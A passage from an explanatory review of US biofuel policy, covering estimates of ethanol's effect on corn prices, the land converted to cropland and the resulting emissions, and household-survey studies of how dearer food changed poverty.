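If each billion gallons raises corn prices by 2–3%, the growth in American ethanol from 3.9 billion gallons in 2005 to 13.4 billion in 2014 would have raised them by about 19–29%. But the 2–3% figure is an average of model results, not a measurement. If most modelers borrowed an elasticity that was too low, averaging in more of their models would not correct the error.

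Long-run models also leave out the years when farmers and buyers are still adjusting. Condon and colleagues found six short-run studies, none peer-reviewed at the time, with an average effect of 8.65% per billion gallons, or 7.65% without the most extreme study. Four of the six estimated how far corn prices would fall if the government relaxed the mandate, mostly during a drought. The estimates depended heavily on whether refiners could quickly stop using ethanol. Babcock assumed they had limited flexibility and found effects of 10–15% per billion gallons, while Tyner and co-authors assumed more flexibility and found about 4%.

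The most extreme estimates come from Roberts and Tran (2012), who calculated in *Commodity Price Adjustment in a Competitive Storage Model* what an ethanol mandate would do to the average price of corn, wheat, rice and soybeans. Prices rose 14–44% with several years to adjust, and 54–383% when the full mandate arrived at once and without warning. Congress gave more notice than that, since the RFS rose in steps, so the upper figures are a poor guide to what actually happened. They do show why the same mandate can be much more damaging if it arrives when stocks are low and farmers have already planted.

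### Using the weather to find elasticities

Simulation models need elasticities, which are hard to estimate from ordinary price data. In 2004, for example, soybean rust, a fungus, appeared in the United States, and some farmers switched from soybeans to corn because fungicide was expensive. Traders expected this, so soybean futures rose while soybean planting fell. An economist who compared prices with plantings might conclude that farmers barely respond to price, or even that they plant less when prices are high.

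To avoid this, economists look for an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by shifting the supposed cause. Roberts and Schlenker used the weather. They fitted a trend to the yield of corn, wheat, rice and soybeans in each major producing country and treated each year's departure from the trend as mostly the result of weather. They then converted the departures to calories and added them up to get one worldwide shock for each year.

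A bad harvest raises this year's price without changing how much people want to eat at a given price, so comparing the fall in consumption with the rise in price gives the demand elasticity. The supply elasticity is harder to estimate, and the method for doing so was new. After a bad harvest, traders run down their stocks, which raises the futures price for the next harvest, and farmers respond by planting more. Last year's weather has little other influence on this year's planting, so comparing the extra production with the rise in the futures price gives the supply elasticity.

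Yields could also respond to prices, for instance if farmers sow more densely when crops are valuable, which would undermine the method. Yields in different countries would then tend to rise and fall together, because all countries face much the same world price, but yields in the two largest producers of each crop don't. Roberts and Schlenker also tried using temperature and rainfall directly, but outside the United States these predicted yields too poorly to give reliable results.

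Across their main statistical models, the supply elasticity was 0.08 to 0.13 and the demand elasticity −0.05 to −0.08. These imply a price rise of about 30% from the US mandate, or 20% after allowing for distillers grains, much as in the previous section's worked example. The published version gives a 95% confidence interval of 14–35% for the 20% estimate. Without the correction for cause and effect, which uses weather-driven prices instead of raw ones, both elasticities are below 0.02 in magnitude and the predicted price rise is almost 200%.

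Roberts and Schlenker predicted ethanol's effect on prices from how the market had responded to bad harvests. They did not observe the effect itself, because the data behind their elasticities stop in 2003, before the boom. A harvest failure usually lasts a year, and a mandate lasts much longer. Their prediction could therefore be too high, because farmers have more time to respond to a lasting change, or too low, because traders can't cover a lasting increase in demand by running down stocks.

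Even if the prediction is right, most of the 2006–08 spike had other causes. Corn rose nearly 300%, from about $2 a bushel to almost $8. Roberts and Schlenker suggest that the other causes likely included growing demand for meat in Asia, drought in Australia, the weak dollar and export bans.

### Evidence from prices and stored grain

Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck (2012) studied the boom years themselves. They estimated how American crop acreage and prices affect each other using a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. They found that moving a million acres of corn from food to ethanol raised the price of corn by 4 cents a bushel in the first year, but the effect then faded. Repeated shifts raised it by up to 10 cents.

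Reviewers report their result for 2007 as a whole in ways that sound different. Khanna, Rajagopal and Zilberman write in *Lessons Learned from U.S. Experience with Biofuels* that ethanol caused 27% of the rise in corn prices. Carter, Rausser and Smith (2017) write in *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* that it added 24 cents, or less than 10% of the price. Both can be true because the price rise was much smaller than the price itself.

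Several studies have instead compared the price of ethanol with the price of corn, and some found almost no link. In one that Condon and colleagues describe, ethanol prices from 2000 to 2007 explained none of the short-run variation in corn prices. This is weak evidence that ethanol production had no effect, because the correlation combines periods when the two prices move together with periods when they move in opposite directions. Expensive oil tends to raise both prices, while new distilleries lower the price of ethanol and raise the price of corn.

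Carter and colleagues used stored grain to separate temporary changes in the corn market from lasting ones. When a drought cuts the harvest, traders sell from storage, and corn for immediate delivery becomes more expensive than corn for delivery after the next harvest. If traders learn that demand will be higher next year, they store more grain, and the futures price rises relative to today's price. A lasting increase in demand uses more grain now and also leads traders to store more for later, so it raises prices by more than a drought of the same size.

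They fitted equations for inventories, futures prices and the gap between futures and cash prices to data from 1961 to 2005, along with an index of world economic activity. They then recalculated 2006 to 2014 as if ethanol had stayed on its earlier, slower trend, while keeping the actual swings in the world economy and the surprises in American harvests. Actual corn prices averaged about 30% more than in this counterfactual, with a 90% confidence interval of 13–54%. The effect was 41% in the 2007 crop year, 9% in 2008 after the financial crisis, and over 50% in both 2010 and 2011. (These are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. In ordinary terms 30% is about 35%, and the peak of 56% in 2011 is 75%.)

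Corn prices rose before most of the new ethanol reached the market. Distillery capacity under construction rose from 1.8 billion gallons at the start of 2006 to 5.6 billion a year later, and traders began storing corn for the new plants. Anyone who compares each year's price only with that year's ethanol production will miss this effect, so Lazear's estimate was probably too low.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it counts every change in the corn market not captured by the harvest surprises and the index of world activity as an effect of ethanol. A lasting shift in Chinese demand for grain, for instance, could show up as an ethanol effect. Carter and colleagues tested the method on 1999 to 2005, before the boom, and estimated that prices were 8% above the counterfactual. That result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it suggests how large the errors could be.

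They also estimated a long-run effect from the pre-2006 equations, without using data from the boom. The 2007 law added about 5.5 billion gallons to the earlier mandate, which takes 1.3 billion bushels of corn after subtracting the feed that distilleries return. They estimated that this raised the long-run price of corn by 31%, with a 90% confidence interval of 5% to 95%. The estimate is a large extrapolation because the extra demand was about as large as a typical year's stocks.

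The central estimate works out to a 5.6% price increase per billion gallons, nearly double the average in the simulation models. Aaron Smith applied the same method to other crops in *Effects of the Renewable Fuel Standard on Corn, Soybean and Wheat Prices* and found that the enlarged mandate raised soybean and wheat prices by about 20%.

### The case for small effects

Taheripour, Baumes and Tyner (2020), in *Economic impacts of the U.S. Renewable Fuel Standard*, reach much lower figures with a short-run model of some markets and a long-run model of the whole economy. They estimate that biofuel production, whatever its cause, raised real crop prices by 1.1–5.5% in 2004–11, and that the RFS accounted for about a tenth of this. The mandate itself would then have raised prices by around half a percent at most. They find that biofuels had even less effect from 2011 to 2016, because production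 was growing more slowly.

American ethanol output grew by roughly 10 billion gallons in the earlier period, so Taheripour and colleagues' upper figure is equivalent to a price increase of about 0.5% per billion gallons. Only a few scenarios in the studies that Condon and colleagues reviewed produced an estimate that low. The figure is probably low partly because Taheripour and colleagues emphasize medium- and long-run effects, which average out spikes like those of 2008 and 2011. Their result therefore describes a settled ethanol industry better than the years of rapid growth, when farmers and traders had much less time to adjust.

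Estimates also depend on whether higher prices raise yields as well as planting. Khanna and colleagues compare an early model in which a 10% rise in the corn price raised corn yields by 2.5% with another in which yields didn't respond at all. They prefer the first, citing a statistical study that found a response of 2.3%. Roberts and Schlenker found that almost all the extra supply came from additional land. In their estimates, a 10% price rise increases the total supply of all four crops by only about 1%, less than half the response the other study found for corn yields alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since American corn growers may have more room to raise yields than wheat or rice farmers elsewhere. But if the higher figure is right, biofuels should raise prices less and need less new land.

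Khanna and colleagues also argue that the effects faded as yields improved. More than ten years after the 2008 spike, corn prices seemed to be returning to historic lows even though ethanol still took a large part of the crop. They cite a meta-analysis of 59 estimates that gives an average long-run effect of 14% on corn prices and around 1% on American consumer prices.

The return of low prices is limited evidence that rising yields offset ethanol's effect. Yields were rising long before the ethanol boom and would have kept rising without it, so corn might now be even cheaper if distilleries used less corn. Only the yield growth caused by high prices, for example through more spending on research, offsets ethanol's effect. Khanna and colleagues think this response was substantial, but falling prices alone can't show how large it was.

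### Separating the mandate from the price of oil

Taheripour and colleagues attribute so little to the RFS because they think expensive oil and the loss of MTBE would have created most of the demand for ethanol anyway, helped by a tax credit of around 50 cents a gallon for fuel blenders. The tax credit was also government policy, so the mandate's small share doesn't show that government support as a whole had little effect.

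Their main evidence is the price of compliance credits. Under the RFS, a fuel supplier that uses too little biofuel can buy credits from one that uses more than required. If the mandate forces suppliers to use ethanol they don't want, the credits become valuable. From 2004 to 2008 they generally cost less than 5 cents a gallon, which suggests suppliers were already using more ethanol than the law required. Lazear made a similar point in 2008, when forecasters expected 9.15 billion gallons of ethanol and the mandate was 9 billion.

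Carter and colleagues object that investors built the distilleries because they knew the mandate was coming. Until early 2007, ethanol after the tax credit cost about as much per gallon as gasoline, although it contains only 65% as much energy, so fuel companies had little reason to want more of it. A distillery takes time to build and is a large investment to risk on the future price of oil, so a guaranteed market is valuable even if the mandate never forces anyone to buy. Taheripour and colleagues agree that the guarantee encouraged construction but think market forces mattered more. Credit prices show only whether the law was forcing purchases at the time, so they can't settle whether the distilleries would have existed without it.

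The answer also depends on how much refiners value ethanol. Carter and colleagues apply a model that Babcock published in 2013 to average gasoline prices from 2007 to 2014. In that model, Americans would have used about 13 billion gallons of ethanol a year without government help if refiners valued it as highly as gasoline, and 7.7 billion if refiners valued it only for its energy. Actual use in 2014 was 13.4 billion gallons. At the simulation models' average price increase of 2.9% per billion gallons, the mandate would have raised the price of corn by about 1% in the first case and 17% in the second.

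Carter and colleagues assume that ethanol use would have reached 8.8 billion gallons without the 2007 law. They point out that ethanol has sold closer to its energy value, and that Babcock's model takes existing distilleries as given. But ethanol also raises the octane of gasoline, which lets refiners produce a cheaper base fuel, so it is probably worth somewhat more than its energy alone.

High oil prices linked the price of corn to the price of fuel. Taheripour and colleagues report that the correlation between crude oil and corn prices was −0.26 from 1988 to 2005 and 0.80 from 2006 to 2008. Some of this link is unrelated to ethanol, because oil prices also affect the cost of growing and moving crops, and a booming world economy raises demand for both oil and crops. But once distilleries could turn corn into a substitute for gasoline, high oil prices let them pay more for corn.

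The mandate matters more when oil is cheap. According to *Commodity Price Volatility in the Biofuel Era*, the mandate seems to have forced some purchases for a few months after oil prices collapsed in late 2008, before the limit on ethanol in ordinary gasoline became the main constraint. Condon and colleagues calculate that each extra $10 on a barrel of oil reduces the effect of ethanol policies on corn prices by about 2 percentage points. Repealing the mandate when oil cost over $100 a barrel would therefore have done little for other corn buyers, because distilleries would still have found it profitable to bid against them.

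## Land models and satellite records: how much land biofuels converted

Higher crop prices give farmers everywhere a reason to plant more, even if they sell nothing to biofuel producers. If an Iowa farmer sells corn to an ethanol plant instead of to an exporter, the exporter's customers look for grain elsewhere, and the world price rises a little. Another farmer, perhaps on another continent, plows up pasture or clears forest because the extra crop is now profitable. Economists call this indirect land-use change.

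No one can directly observe how much land biofuels converted. A satellite can record the loss of a patch of Brazilian forest, but the farmer who cleared it responded to a price affected by oil, droughts and Chinese demand as well as biofuels. The link between biofuels and land conversion is hard to isolate even in a simulation. *Land-use change and greenhouse gas emissions from corn and cellulosic ethanol* divides its results into domestic and foreign land because GTAP, a widely used model of the world economy, can't separate direct conversion from indirect. Every estimate therefore depends on a counterfactual with less biofuel.

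### The 2008 estimates

Early studies of ethanol's climate effect counted emissions from the farm, the distillery and the vehicle, but not from land cleared elsewhere. On that basis corn ethanol emitted about 74 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule (MJ) of energy in the fuel, 20% less than gasoline's 92.

Timothy Searchinger and colleagues added the missing land in *Use of U.S. croplands for biofuels increases greenhouse gases* (2008), using a partial equilibrium model of world farming. According to Khanna and colleagues, the study found that 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol would lead farmers to convert about 27 million acres worldwide, or 1.8 million acres per billion gallons. Searchinger's team assumed that new fields in each region would replace forest, savanna and grassland in the same proportions as in the 1990s. They also assumed that clearing releases all the carbon in the plants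 and a quarter of the carbon in the soil.

Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, this adds 104 grams per MJ, which makes ethanol's emissions almost twice those of gasoline. The 30-year period is an accounting convention. Ethanol's yearly saving of 18 grams would take roughly 170 years to make up for the initial release of about 3,100 grams (104 × 30). The published figure is 167 years.

In the same issue of *Science*, Joseph Fargione and colleagues published *Land clearing and the biofuel carbon debt*. They defined the debt as the carbon dioxide released in the first 50 years after land is cleared for a fuel crop. Sugarcane ethanol from former Brazilian savanna would take about 17 years to offset this release, corn ethanol from American grassland about 93, and palm biodiesel from drained peatland rainforest about 420. Calculating these figures doesn't require an economic model because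 they apply to an acre already cleared, so they don't show how many acres are cleared because of biofuels.

Keith Kline and Virginia Dale of Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected that people clear land for many interacting reasons, including culture, technology and population growth, and that a single crop market can't explain the clearing. Fargione's team correctly answered that biofuels can add to the clearing even when there are other causes, but this doesn't establish how much they add.

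### Why later estimates fell

Thomas Hertel and colleagues used GTAP to estimate land conversion in *Effects of U.S. Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010). Khanna and colleagues report the Hertel group's estimate as the equivalent of 0.8 million acres per billion gallons, less than half of Searchinger's. Most later estimates were lower still. The table combines figures from Khanna and colleagues with regulators' figures reported by Lark, Hendricks and colleagues in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022).

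| Estimate for corn ethanol | Emissions from land-use change (grams per MJ) |
|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 |
| EPA's analysis of the enlarged RFS, 2010 | 26 |
| California's fuel regulator, values for 2019 | 20 |
| Later GTAP versions, without more intensive use of cropland | 13 |
| Updated version of the model behind Searchinger's estimate, 2019 | 10 (lower bound) |
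| Later GTAP versions, with more intensive use of cropland | 9 |
| GREET, a US government laboratory's model, 2020 | 7 |

Part of the fall comes from how the models treat crop yields. The more farmers can get from existing fields, the less land they need to clear. Yields respond to price in Hertel's model but not in Searchinger's. Later GTAP versions assume a slightly stronger response than Hertel's, with American yields rising 3% when the price rises 10%.

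Later versions of GTAP also let farmers harvest the same field more than once a year or bring idle cropland back into use. *The impact of considering land intensification and updated data* simulates American ethanol growing from its 2011 level to 15 billion gallons, which increases the world's corn area by 1.53 million acres. Of these, 0.86 million come from land used for other crops and 0.32 million from "cropland pasture", land that farmers alternate between crops and grazing. Double cropping and idle land supply half of the remaining 0.35 million acres, so total cropland grows by only 0.17 million acres, or about 0.15 million per billion gallons of added ethanol.

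This total doesn't count the cropland pasture as new cropland. Counting it would make the conversion nearly three times as large. Whether it should count depends on how long the land has been under grass and how much carbon its soil has regained, and the answer varies from field to field.

The assumption about yields is also open to doubt. Roberts and Schlenker's evidence from bad harvests, described in the previous section, suggests that almost all extra supply comes from additional land. Berry and colleagues estimate that a 10% price rise expands the area of the four staple crops by 1%. Farmers plant those crops on roughly 1.6 billion acres, so by that estimate a 20% price rise would add about 32 million acres, more than Searchinger's total. Some of that would come from land switched from other crops or from second harvests on the same land, so it isn't an estimate of clearing. But it is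 a reason not to assume that the newest models are right.

Food demand affects the land estimates too. In the worked example for grain, existing users give up about a third of what the new buyer takes. If they didn't cut back, the increase in production would have to be about 50% larger, and farmers would need correspondingly more land. Lark and colleagues point out that several climate assessments of the RFS, including Hertel's, include a fall in world consumption of food and feed. An estimate of land conversion can therefore be low because people eat less in the model, which is the harm that critics of biofuels worried about.

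The amount of land converted per gallon also depends on timing. Khanna and colleagues describe a model in which ethanol production rises gradually and the land converted per billion gallons falls from about 0.35 million acres in 2007 to 0.12 million in 2012. It falls partly because a converted field can supply a distillery every year, and partly because yields keep rising.

Austin, Jones and Clark, in *A review of domestic land use change attributable to U.S. biofuel policy*, compared 29 studies of land within the United States. Simulation models estimated from 0.01 million to 2.45 million acres of new cropland per billion gallons. The average was 0.43 million acres in global models and 0.99 million in models of the United States alone, probably because global models let other countries grow more of the replacement crops, which moves some of the land conversion abroad.

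Estimates of how American cropland would have changed without more biofuel differed even more. In one study it would have grown by 17 million acres between 2007 and 2012, while in another it would have shrunk by 6.3 million acres between 2004 and 2011. Both changes are larger than most estimates of ethanol's effect on cropland.

### What happened on American fields

Studies based on observed land use agree more closely. Austin and colleagues found national estimates of 0.38 to 0.66 million acres per billion gallons. In a study published at about the same time, Lark and colleagues combined price estimates with records of observed land use and arrived at a higher figure.

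Like Carter and colleagues, they attribute 5.5 billion gallons a year to the 2007 law, and they find similar price increases of roughly 30% for corn and 20% for soybeans and wheat. The two studies use the same method and Aaron Smith worked on both, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They then used the crop histories of 3.6 million fields to calculate how likely a farmer is to plant corn, given last year's crop and current prices. Higher prices led farmers to plant 6.9 million more acres of corn a year on existing cropland, an 8.7% increase, often by growing corn on the same field year after year.

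To estimate the change in total cropland, they used the National Resources Inventory, a government survey that tracks land use at sampled points. From the changes between 2000 and 2012, they estimated how profits from farming affect the movement of land between crops, pasture and the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep land under grass or other permanent cover for 10 to 15 years. They then applied their price increases to 2008–16 and estimated that farmers converted 4.4 million more acres to crops than they otherwise would have, and took about 1 million fewer acres out of crops. This made total cropland 5.2 million acres, or 2.4%, larger.

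That works out to 0.94 million acres per billion gallons, more than Hertel estimated for the whole world. Lark and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.2 million acres, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the price effect. The interval for the effect on the corn price alone runs from 5% to 70%, so the uncertainty about land is much wider than they report.

The lost plant and soil carbon comes to 30 grams per MJ of ethanol, and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, from extra fertilizer adds another 9. In 2010 the EPA had expected changes in American land use to reduce emissions by about 4 grams. Lark and colleagues replace that figure with their 39 grams, which raises the EPA's total for ethanol to 116 grams, 24% above gasoline. The same substitution in GREET gives 90 grams, 3% below gasoline. Ethanol loses most of its climate advantage either way, but whether it is worse than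 gasoline depends on whose figures are used for the rest of the process.

### Misclassified grassland and other objections

Satellite maps classify each small square of land by how its greenness changes over the year. Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, explain that cropland greens up sharply from spring to summer and fades by fall, while grass is greener in spring and fall. A field left idle for a few years looks much like grassland, which can distort estimates of how much land was converted.

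Errors in satellite maps can make land appear to change use when it hasn't. Suppose a map wrongly labels 5% of a county's permanent cropland as grass one year and labels it correctly a few years later. Farmers then seem to have plowed up new land equal to 5% of the county's cropland, twice the increase that Lark and colleagues attribute to the RFS nationwide. Mistakes in the opposite direction can cancel this out, but only if the maps' accuracy stays the same. If later maps identify crops more accurately, cropland will seem to expand even where nothing has changed.

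The other distortion affects carbon, because a farmer may really have plowed the field, but land that was idle for four years has usually stored much less carbon than old grassland. Taheripour and colleagues checked aerial photographs of places in Knox County, Nebraska, and Wayne County, Iowa. They found that fields on Lark's map of new cropland had often been idle for less than ten years and seemed to go in and out of production with the price of corn. The check was small, and they picked the two counties partly because the map showed a lot of conversion there.

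Lark and colleagues' *Reply to Taheripour et al.* (2022) mainly argues that the estimate of how much land farmers converted came from the survey, which records pasture and conservation land separately, rather than from satellites. That answers the objection about area but is less convincing on carbon, because they used the satellite maps to choose the places whose soils and vegetation went into their emissions model. They do point out that conservation land has been out of crops for at least a decade, and that 36% of it in 2013–16 had been enrolled for at least two contracts.

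Taheripour and colleagues also argue that the soil model overstates carbon losses by a factor of two to eight where the true loss is small. Lark and colleagues respond that many of the grasslands the model is based on had previously been farmed, grazed or mown, and that no one has rigorously tested the rival models against field measurements. Using the EPA's figures for the rest of the process, ethanol's emissions would still be about 8% above gasoline's if the loss of land carbon were halved, but about 4% below if it were divided by eight.

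Another objection is that the study counts nitrous oxide from fertilizer twice. The reply shows that the EPA's method keeps the two sources of nitrous oxide separate, which defends the 24% figure against this objection. The objection may still apply to GREET, whose fertilizer data already reflect what farmers apply. Without the 9 grams, ethanol's emissions under GREET would be 13% below gasoline's.

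Taheripour and colleagues also note that Congress cut funding for the conservation program, so some land would have left it regardless of the price of corn. Lark and colleagues allow for when contracts expire, but their reply doesn't address the budget. Still, owners could have kept some of that land in grass if crops had been less profitable.

Taheripour and colleagues' argument about yields is weaker. They calculate that better yields since 2008, together with distillers grains, would have freed 4.3 million acres of corn land even after supplying the extra ethanol. But yields would probably have risen without the law too, and farmers could then have retired more land.

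They also found it odd that in some counties cropland grew by more than 2,000 acres for each extra acre of corn. Lark and colleagues explain that farmers at the edge of the Corn Belt switch from other crops to corn, which raises the price of those other crops. Farmers in the Great Plains, where there is more grassland to plow, then expand their cropland, which is indirect land-use change within a single country.

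Some of the conversion may have been temporary. Khanna and colleagues, whose lead author also signed the critique of Lark, cite a study in which higher corn prices raised total crop acreage by 2% between 2008 and 2012. Prices then fell, and by 2014 acreage was only 0.5% above its 2008 level, though the soil carbon lost in conversion takes much longer to return.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's assessment

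EPA's *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025) is the agency's third such report to Congress and the first that tries to separate the effects of the RFS from other causes of biofuel growth. The EPA concludes that the RFS increased biofuel use modestly and therefore did modest environmental harm, while the biofuel industry as a whole had larger effects. The outgoing agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, complained of "critical omissions" and "overreach", according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025).

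The 2023 draft of the report attributed between 0 and 20% of cropland expansion to the RFS. According to Growth Energy (2023), an association of biofuel producers, the upper end came from multiplying 2.1 billion gallons of ethanol by 884,000 acres per billion gallons, which gives about 1.9 million acres. Growth Energy objected that the two numbers came from different studies. The study used for the ethanol volume found only 160,000 acres of expansion between 2011 and 2016, and the study used for the acres per billion gallons covered only land within 25 miles of ethanol plants, where expansion is likely to be greatest.

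That is a fair criticism of the draft's upper limit. Still, its 884,000 acres per billion gallons is close to the 940,000 implied by Lark and colleagues. The draft's upper estimate of total conversion is much lower than theirs mainly because it attributes 2.1 billion gallons of ethanol to the law, while they attribute 5.5 billion. Much of the apparent dispute about land is therefore about how much ethanol the market would have produced anyway, which the previous section discussed.

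EPA's *Biological Evaluation of the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Set 2 Rule* (2026), which covers the 2026–27 fuel requirements, uses a lower figure for corn ethanol, which works out to 0.44 million acres per billion gallons. Its figure for soybean biodiesel works out to 0.96 million. It estimates that the volumes first proposed could increase American cropland by as much as 3.7 million acres by 2027, mostly for soybeans, and that the final volumes would add less. Wang and Khanna (2023), in *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US*, estimate 0.78 to 1.5 million acres per billion gallons of biodiesel, so the EPA's soybean figure isn't unusually high.

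The EPA calls its projections "somewhat hypothetical", partly because fuel producers could import more oil or take soybean oil from other buyers, in which case American farmers might not plant more soybeans. But those other buyers would still need to replace the oil they lost.

### Palm oil and the Amazon

Food manufacturers can replace soybean or rapeseed oil with palm oil, most of which comes from Indonesia and Malaysia. The area of oil palm in the two countries more than doubled between 2000 and 2015. Companies and smallholders planted some of the palms on large areas of cleared rainforest and drained peat, and the peat keeps releasing carbon for decades.

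It is much less clear how much of this conversion biofuels caused. In *US biofuel production and policy*, Taheripour and Tyner (2020) examine the claim that American policy is responsible. They accept that the policy can cause some conversion in Southeast Asia because vegetable oils substitute for one another, and they use a version of GTAP to estimate how much. The estimate depends on how readily buyers switch between oils. Soybean biodiesel should cause more conversion than corn ethanol because it takes vegetable oil directly off the market.

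European drivers also used diesel made from palm oil itself, a use the EU later restricted, and Indonesia has its own blending mandate. But demand for cooking oil from growing Asian populations, income from timber and local decisions about land rights also encouraged planting. The same plantation can supply palm oil for both fuel and frying, so tracing shipments can't show which buyer caused the clearing. Even a small contribution from biofuels could matter for the climate, because they take longer to offset the carbon released by clearing peatland than for any other type of land Fargione's team studied.

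Eugenio Arima and colleagues (2011) found some statistical evidence of displacement in Brazil when they compared 761 municipalities in the Amazon region between 2003 and 2008. Where soybean farmers took over old pasture, ranchers seemed to move to the forest frontier. The model implied that 10% less soybean expansion into pasture would have reduced deforestation in heavily forested municipalities by up to 40%. That is almost seven acres of forest for each acre of soybeans, too much for displacement alone to explain. Ranchers may have used the money from selling their land to buy larger areas of cheap forest, or something else, such as new roads, may have caused both the soybean expansion and the deforestation.

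The damage from a new demand can therefore occur far from the buyer and affect people who have no dealings with the buyer. None of these land studies considers electricity, but a data center could have a similar effect through fuel and power plants elsewhere on the grid. A data center takes up little land itself, but when it draws more power, grid operators may run a coal plant in another state for longer, and people living near that plant breathe the smoke. If gas plants run more instead, they compete for fuel with homes and factories that may be on a different grid. This is easier to trace than land clearing because grid operators record what each power plant generates, but researchers still have to estimate which plants would have run without the data center.

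## Household surveys: who lost and who gained from dearer food

The higher crop prices that led farmers to cultivate new land also left some people worse off and others better off. Most of the world's poor live in the countryside and many of them farm, so it isn't obvious that expensive food makes them poorer. Economists have tried to find out by combining price changes with surveys of what households earn, grow and eat.

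### Net buyers and net sellers

According to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), Angus Deaton argued in 1989 that the immediate effect of higher food prices on a household depends on whether it produces more food than it consumes. A household that sells more food than it buys, a net seller, gains when prices rise, while a net buyer loses. Many poor farmers are net buyers because their plots are too small to feed them all year.

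If food prices rise by 10%, a household that buys all its food and spends 50% of its income on it needs an extra 5% of its income to keep buying the same things. A household that also buys all its food but spends 10% of its income on it needs an extra 1%. If the first household earns $2,000 a year and the second $60,000, the extra spending is $100 and $600. The richer household pays more in dollars, but the poorer one had only $1,000 for everything except food and must now spend a tenth of that on food.

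If the poorer household also sells crops worth 30% of its income, its net purchases are 20% of income, so the price rise costs it 2% of its income instead of 5%. With sales worth 70% of its income, it would gain 2%.

Dearer food can also raise farm wages, because farmers who want to grow more need more workers. If the poorer household sells no crops and lives entirely on farm wages, its pay has to rise by 5% to make up for food costing 10% more. This means an elasticity of wages with respect to food prices of 0.5. Much of the disagreement over food prices and poverty is about whether the actual elasticity is above or below 0.5, and how long wages take to respond.

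### Estimates for the 2008 crisis

Ivanic and Martin (2008), in *Implications of Higher Global Food Prices for Poverty in Low-Income Countries*, applied Deaton's approach to surveys from nine countries: Bolivia, Cambodia, Madagascar, Malawi, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Peru, Vietnam and Zambia. Each survey covered at least a thousand households. They calculated each household's change in real income by multiplying the change in the price of each food by the household's net sales of it. They then counted how many households crossed a poverty line of about a dollar a day per person.

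The first simulation raised the prices of seven foods by 10%. Poverty rose by 2.1 percentage points in Nicaragua and 1.8 in Madagascar. In Pakistan it fell slightly in the countryside but rose by more in the cities. Vietnam was the main exception. A 10% rise in the price of rice alone cut national poverty there by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, because land is fairly evenly distributed, so many poor families have rice to sell and few rural people are landless laborers.

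With the actual price increases of 2005–07, the poverty rate rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, or 2.7 after allowing for higher wages for unskilled workers. Ivanic and Martin then made a rougher calculation that included the further increases of early 2008 and assumed that two-thirds of the rise in world prices reached local markets. This gave an average increase of 4.5 points, or about 105 million more people in poverty among the 2.3 billion in low-income countries.

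The 105 million became one of the best-known figures of the crisis, but it is a weak estimate. It is a simple average across countries, so Nicaragua counts as much as the far more populous Pakistan. India, with about half of those 2.3 billion people, was not in the sample, and its government restricted exports to hold down prices at home. The figure also covers the whole rise in food prices, and biofuels caused only part of that rise.

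Ivanic, Martin and Zaman (2011), in *Estimating the Short-Run Poverty Impacts of the 2010–11 Surge in Food Prices*, put the increase in poverty from the next spike at 44 million people. The poverty rate rose by 1.1 percentage points in low-income countries and 0.7 in middle-income ones.

### The American mandate and Indian households

Most poverty studies start from a rise in food prices, whatever caused it. Chakravorty, Hubert and Marchand (2019), in *Food for fuel*, instead traced the effect of the RFS on individual households in India. They ran a model of world food and fuel markets with and without the mandate. In the model, the mandate made wheat about 13% more expensive in 2022, corn 10% and rice 8%, while the price of sugar hardly changed.

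They applied these increases to India's National Sample Survey, which covers roughly 100,000 households and records what people buy and which industry they work in. They compared districts in 2004–05 and 2009–10 and estimated that a 10% rise in food prices raises rural wages in food production by about 2% for workers who can't read and 3% for those who can.

Higher food prices cost the poorest tenth of rural households about 6% of their spending, but they gained 7% from higher wages, which left them slightly better off. The poorest tenth of urban households also lost about 6% but gained almost nothing, because few of them work in farming. Overall, the mandate pushed about 25 million people below $1.25 a day. At least three-quarters of them were in villages, where far more people live just above the poverty line.

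The 7% wage gain looks too high. Wheat has the largest average price increase of any food in the household calculations, 13%, and even that would raise wages by less than 4% at the estimated elasticities. To gain 7%, a household would need wages from food production worth almost twice its total spending. If the gain is overstated, the mandate would push more people into poverty than the study estimates.

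Other choices probably make the estimate too high. Chakravorty and colleagues leave out farm profits because, they argue, the poor own little. A smallholder who sells rice at a better price therefore gains nothing in their calculation. They also model the full mandate of 36 billion gallons, including a large volume of fuel from grasses and other plant fiber that companies mostly never produced. In the model, the mandate moves 28 million hectares (about 69 million acres) of American land from food to fuel, more than twice the area needed for this year's ethanol. The 25 million is therefore a projection for a much larger program than the one that exists.

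Another version of the calculation assumes that Indian prices follow world prices only as closely as they did from 2005 to 2011. Just 18% of a rise in the world price of rice then reaches Indian shoppers, and none of a rise in the price of wheat. The number of new poor falls only slightly, from 25.6 million to 24.8 million. One reason is that farm wages also rise less. The other is that the study still assumes world price rises are passed on in full for "other food", which includes vegetables, fruit, spices and cooking oil. This category accounts for over 90% of the average rural household's remaining loss on food, calculated by multiplying price increases by households' budget shares. The assumption is plausible for cooking oil, much of which India imports, but less so for vegetables.

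### When wages and harvests respond

Seven years after their first estimate, Ivanic and Martin (2015), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Food Price Changes on Poverty*, extended the method to 31 countries that together have about half the developing world's population. They also modeled each country's economy to estimate how wages and harvests would respond. They considered price rises caused by something other than poor harvests in those countries, and gave biofuel demand in rich countries as an example. The table shows the estimated change in the share of the world's people living on less than $1.25 a day, in percentage points.

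| What can adjust | Food prices up 10% | Up 50% | Up 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run: only what people eat | +0.8 | +5.8 | +13 |
| Medium run: also wages and harvests | −1.2 | −4.8 | −7.6 |
| Long run: also where capital and land are used | −1.4 | −5.8 | −8.7 |

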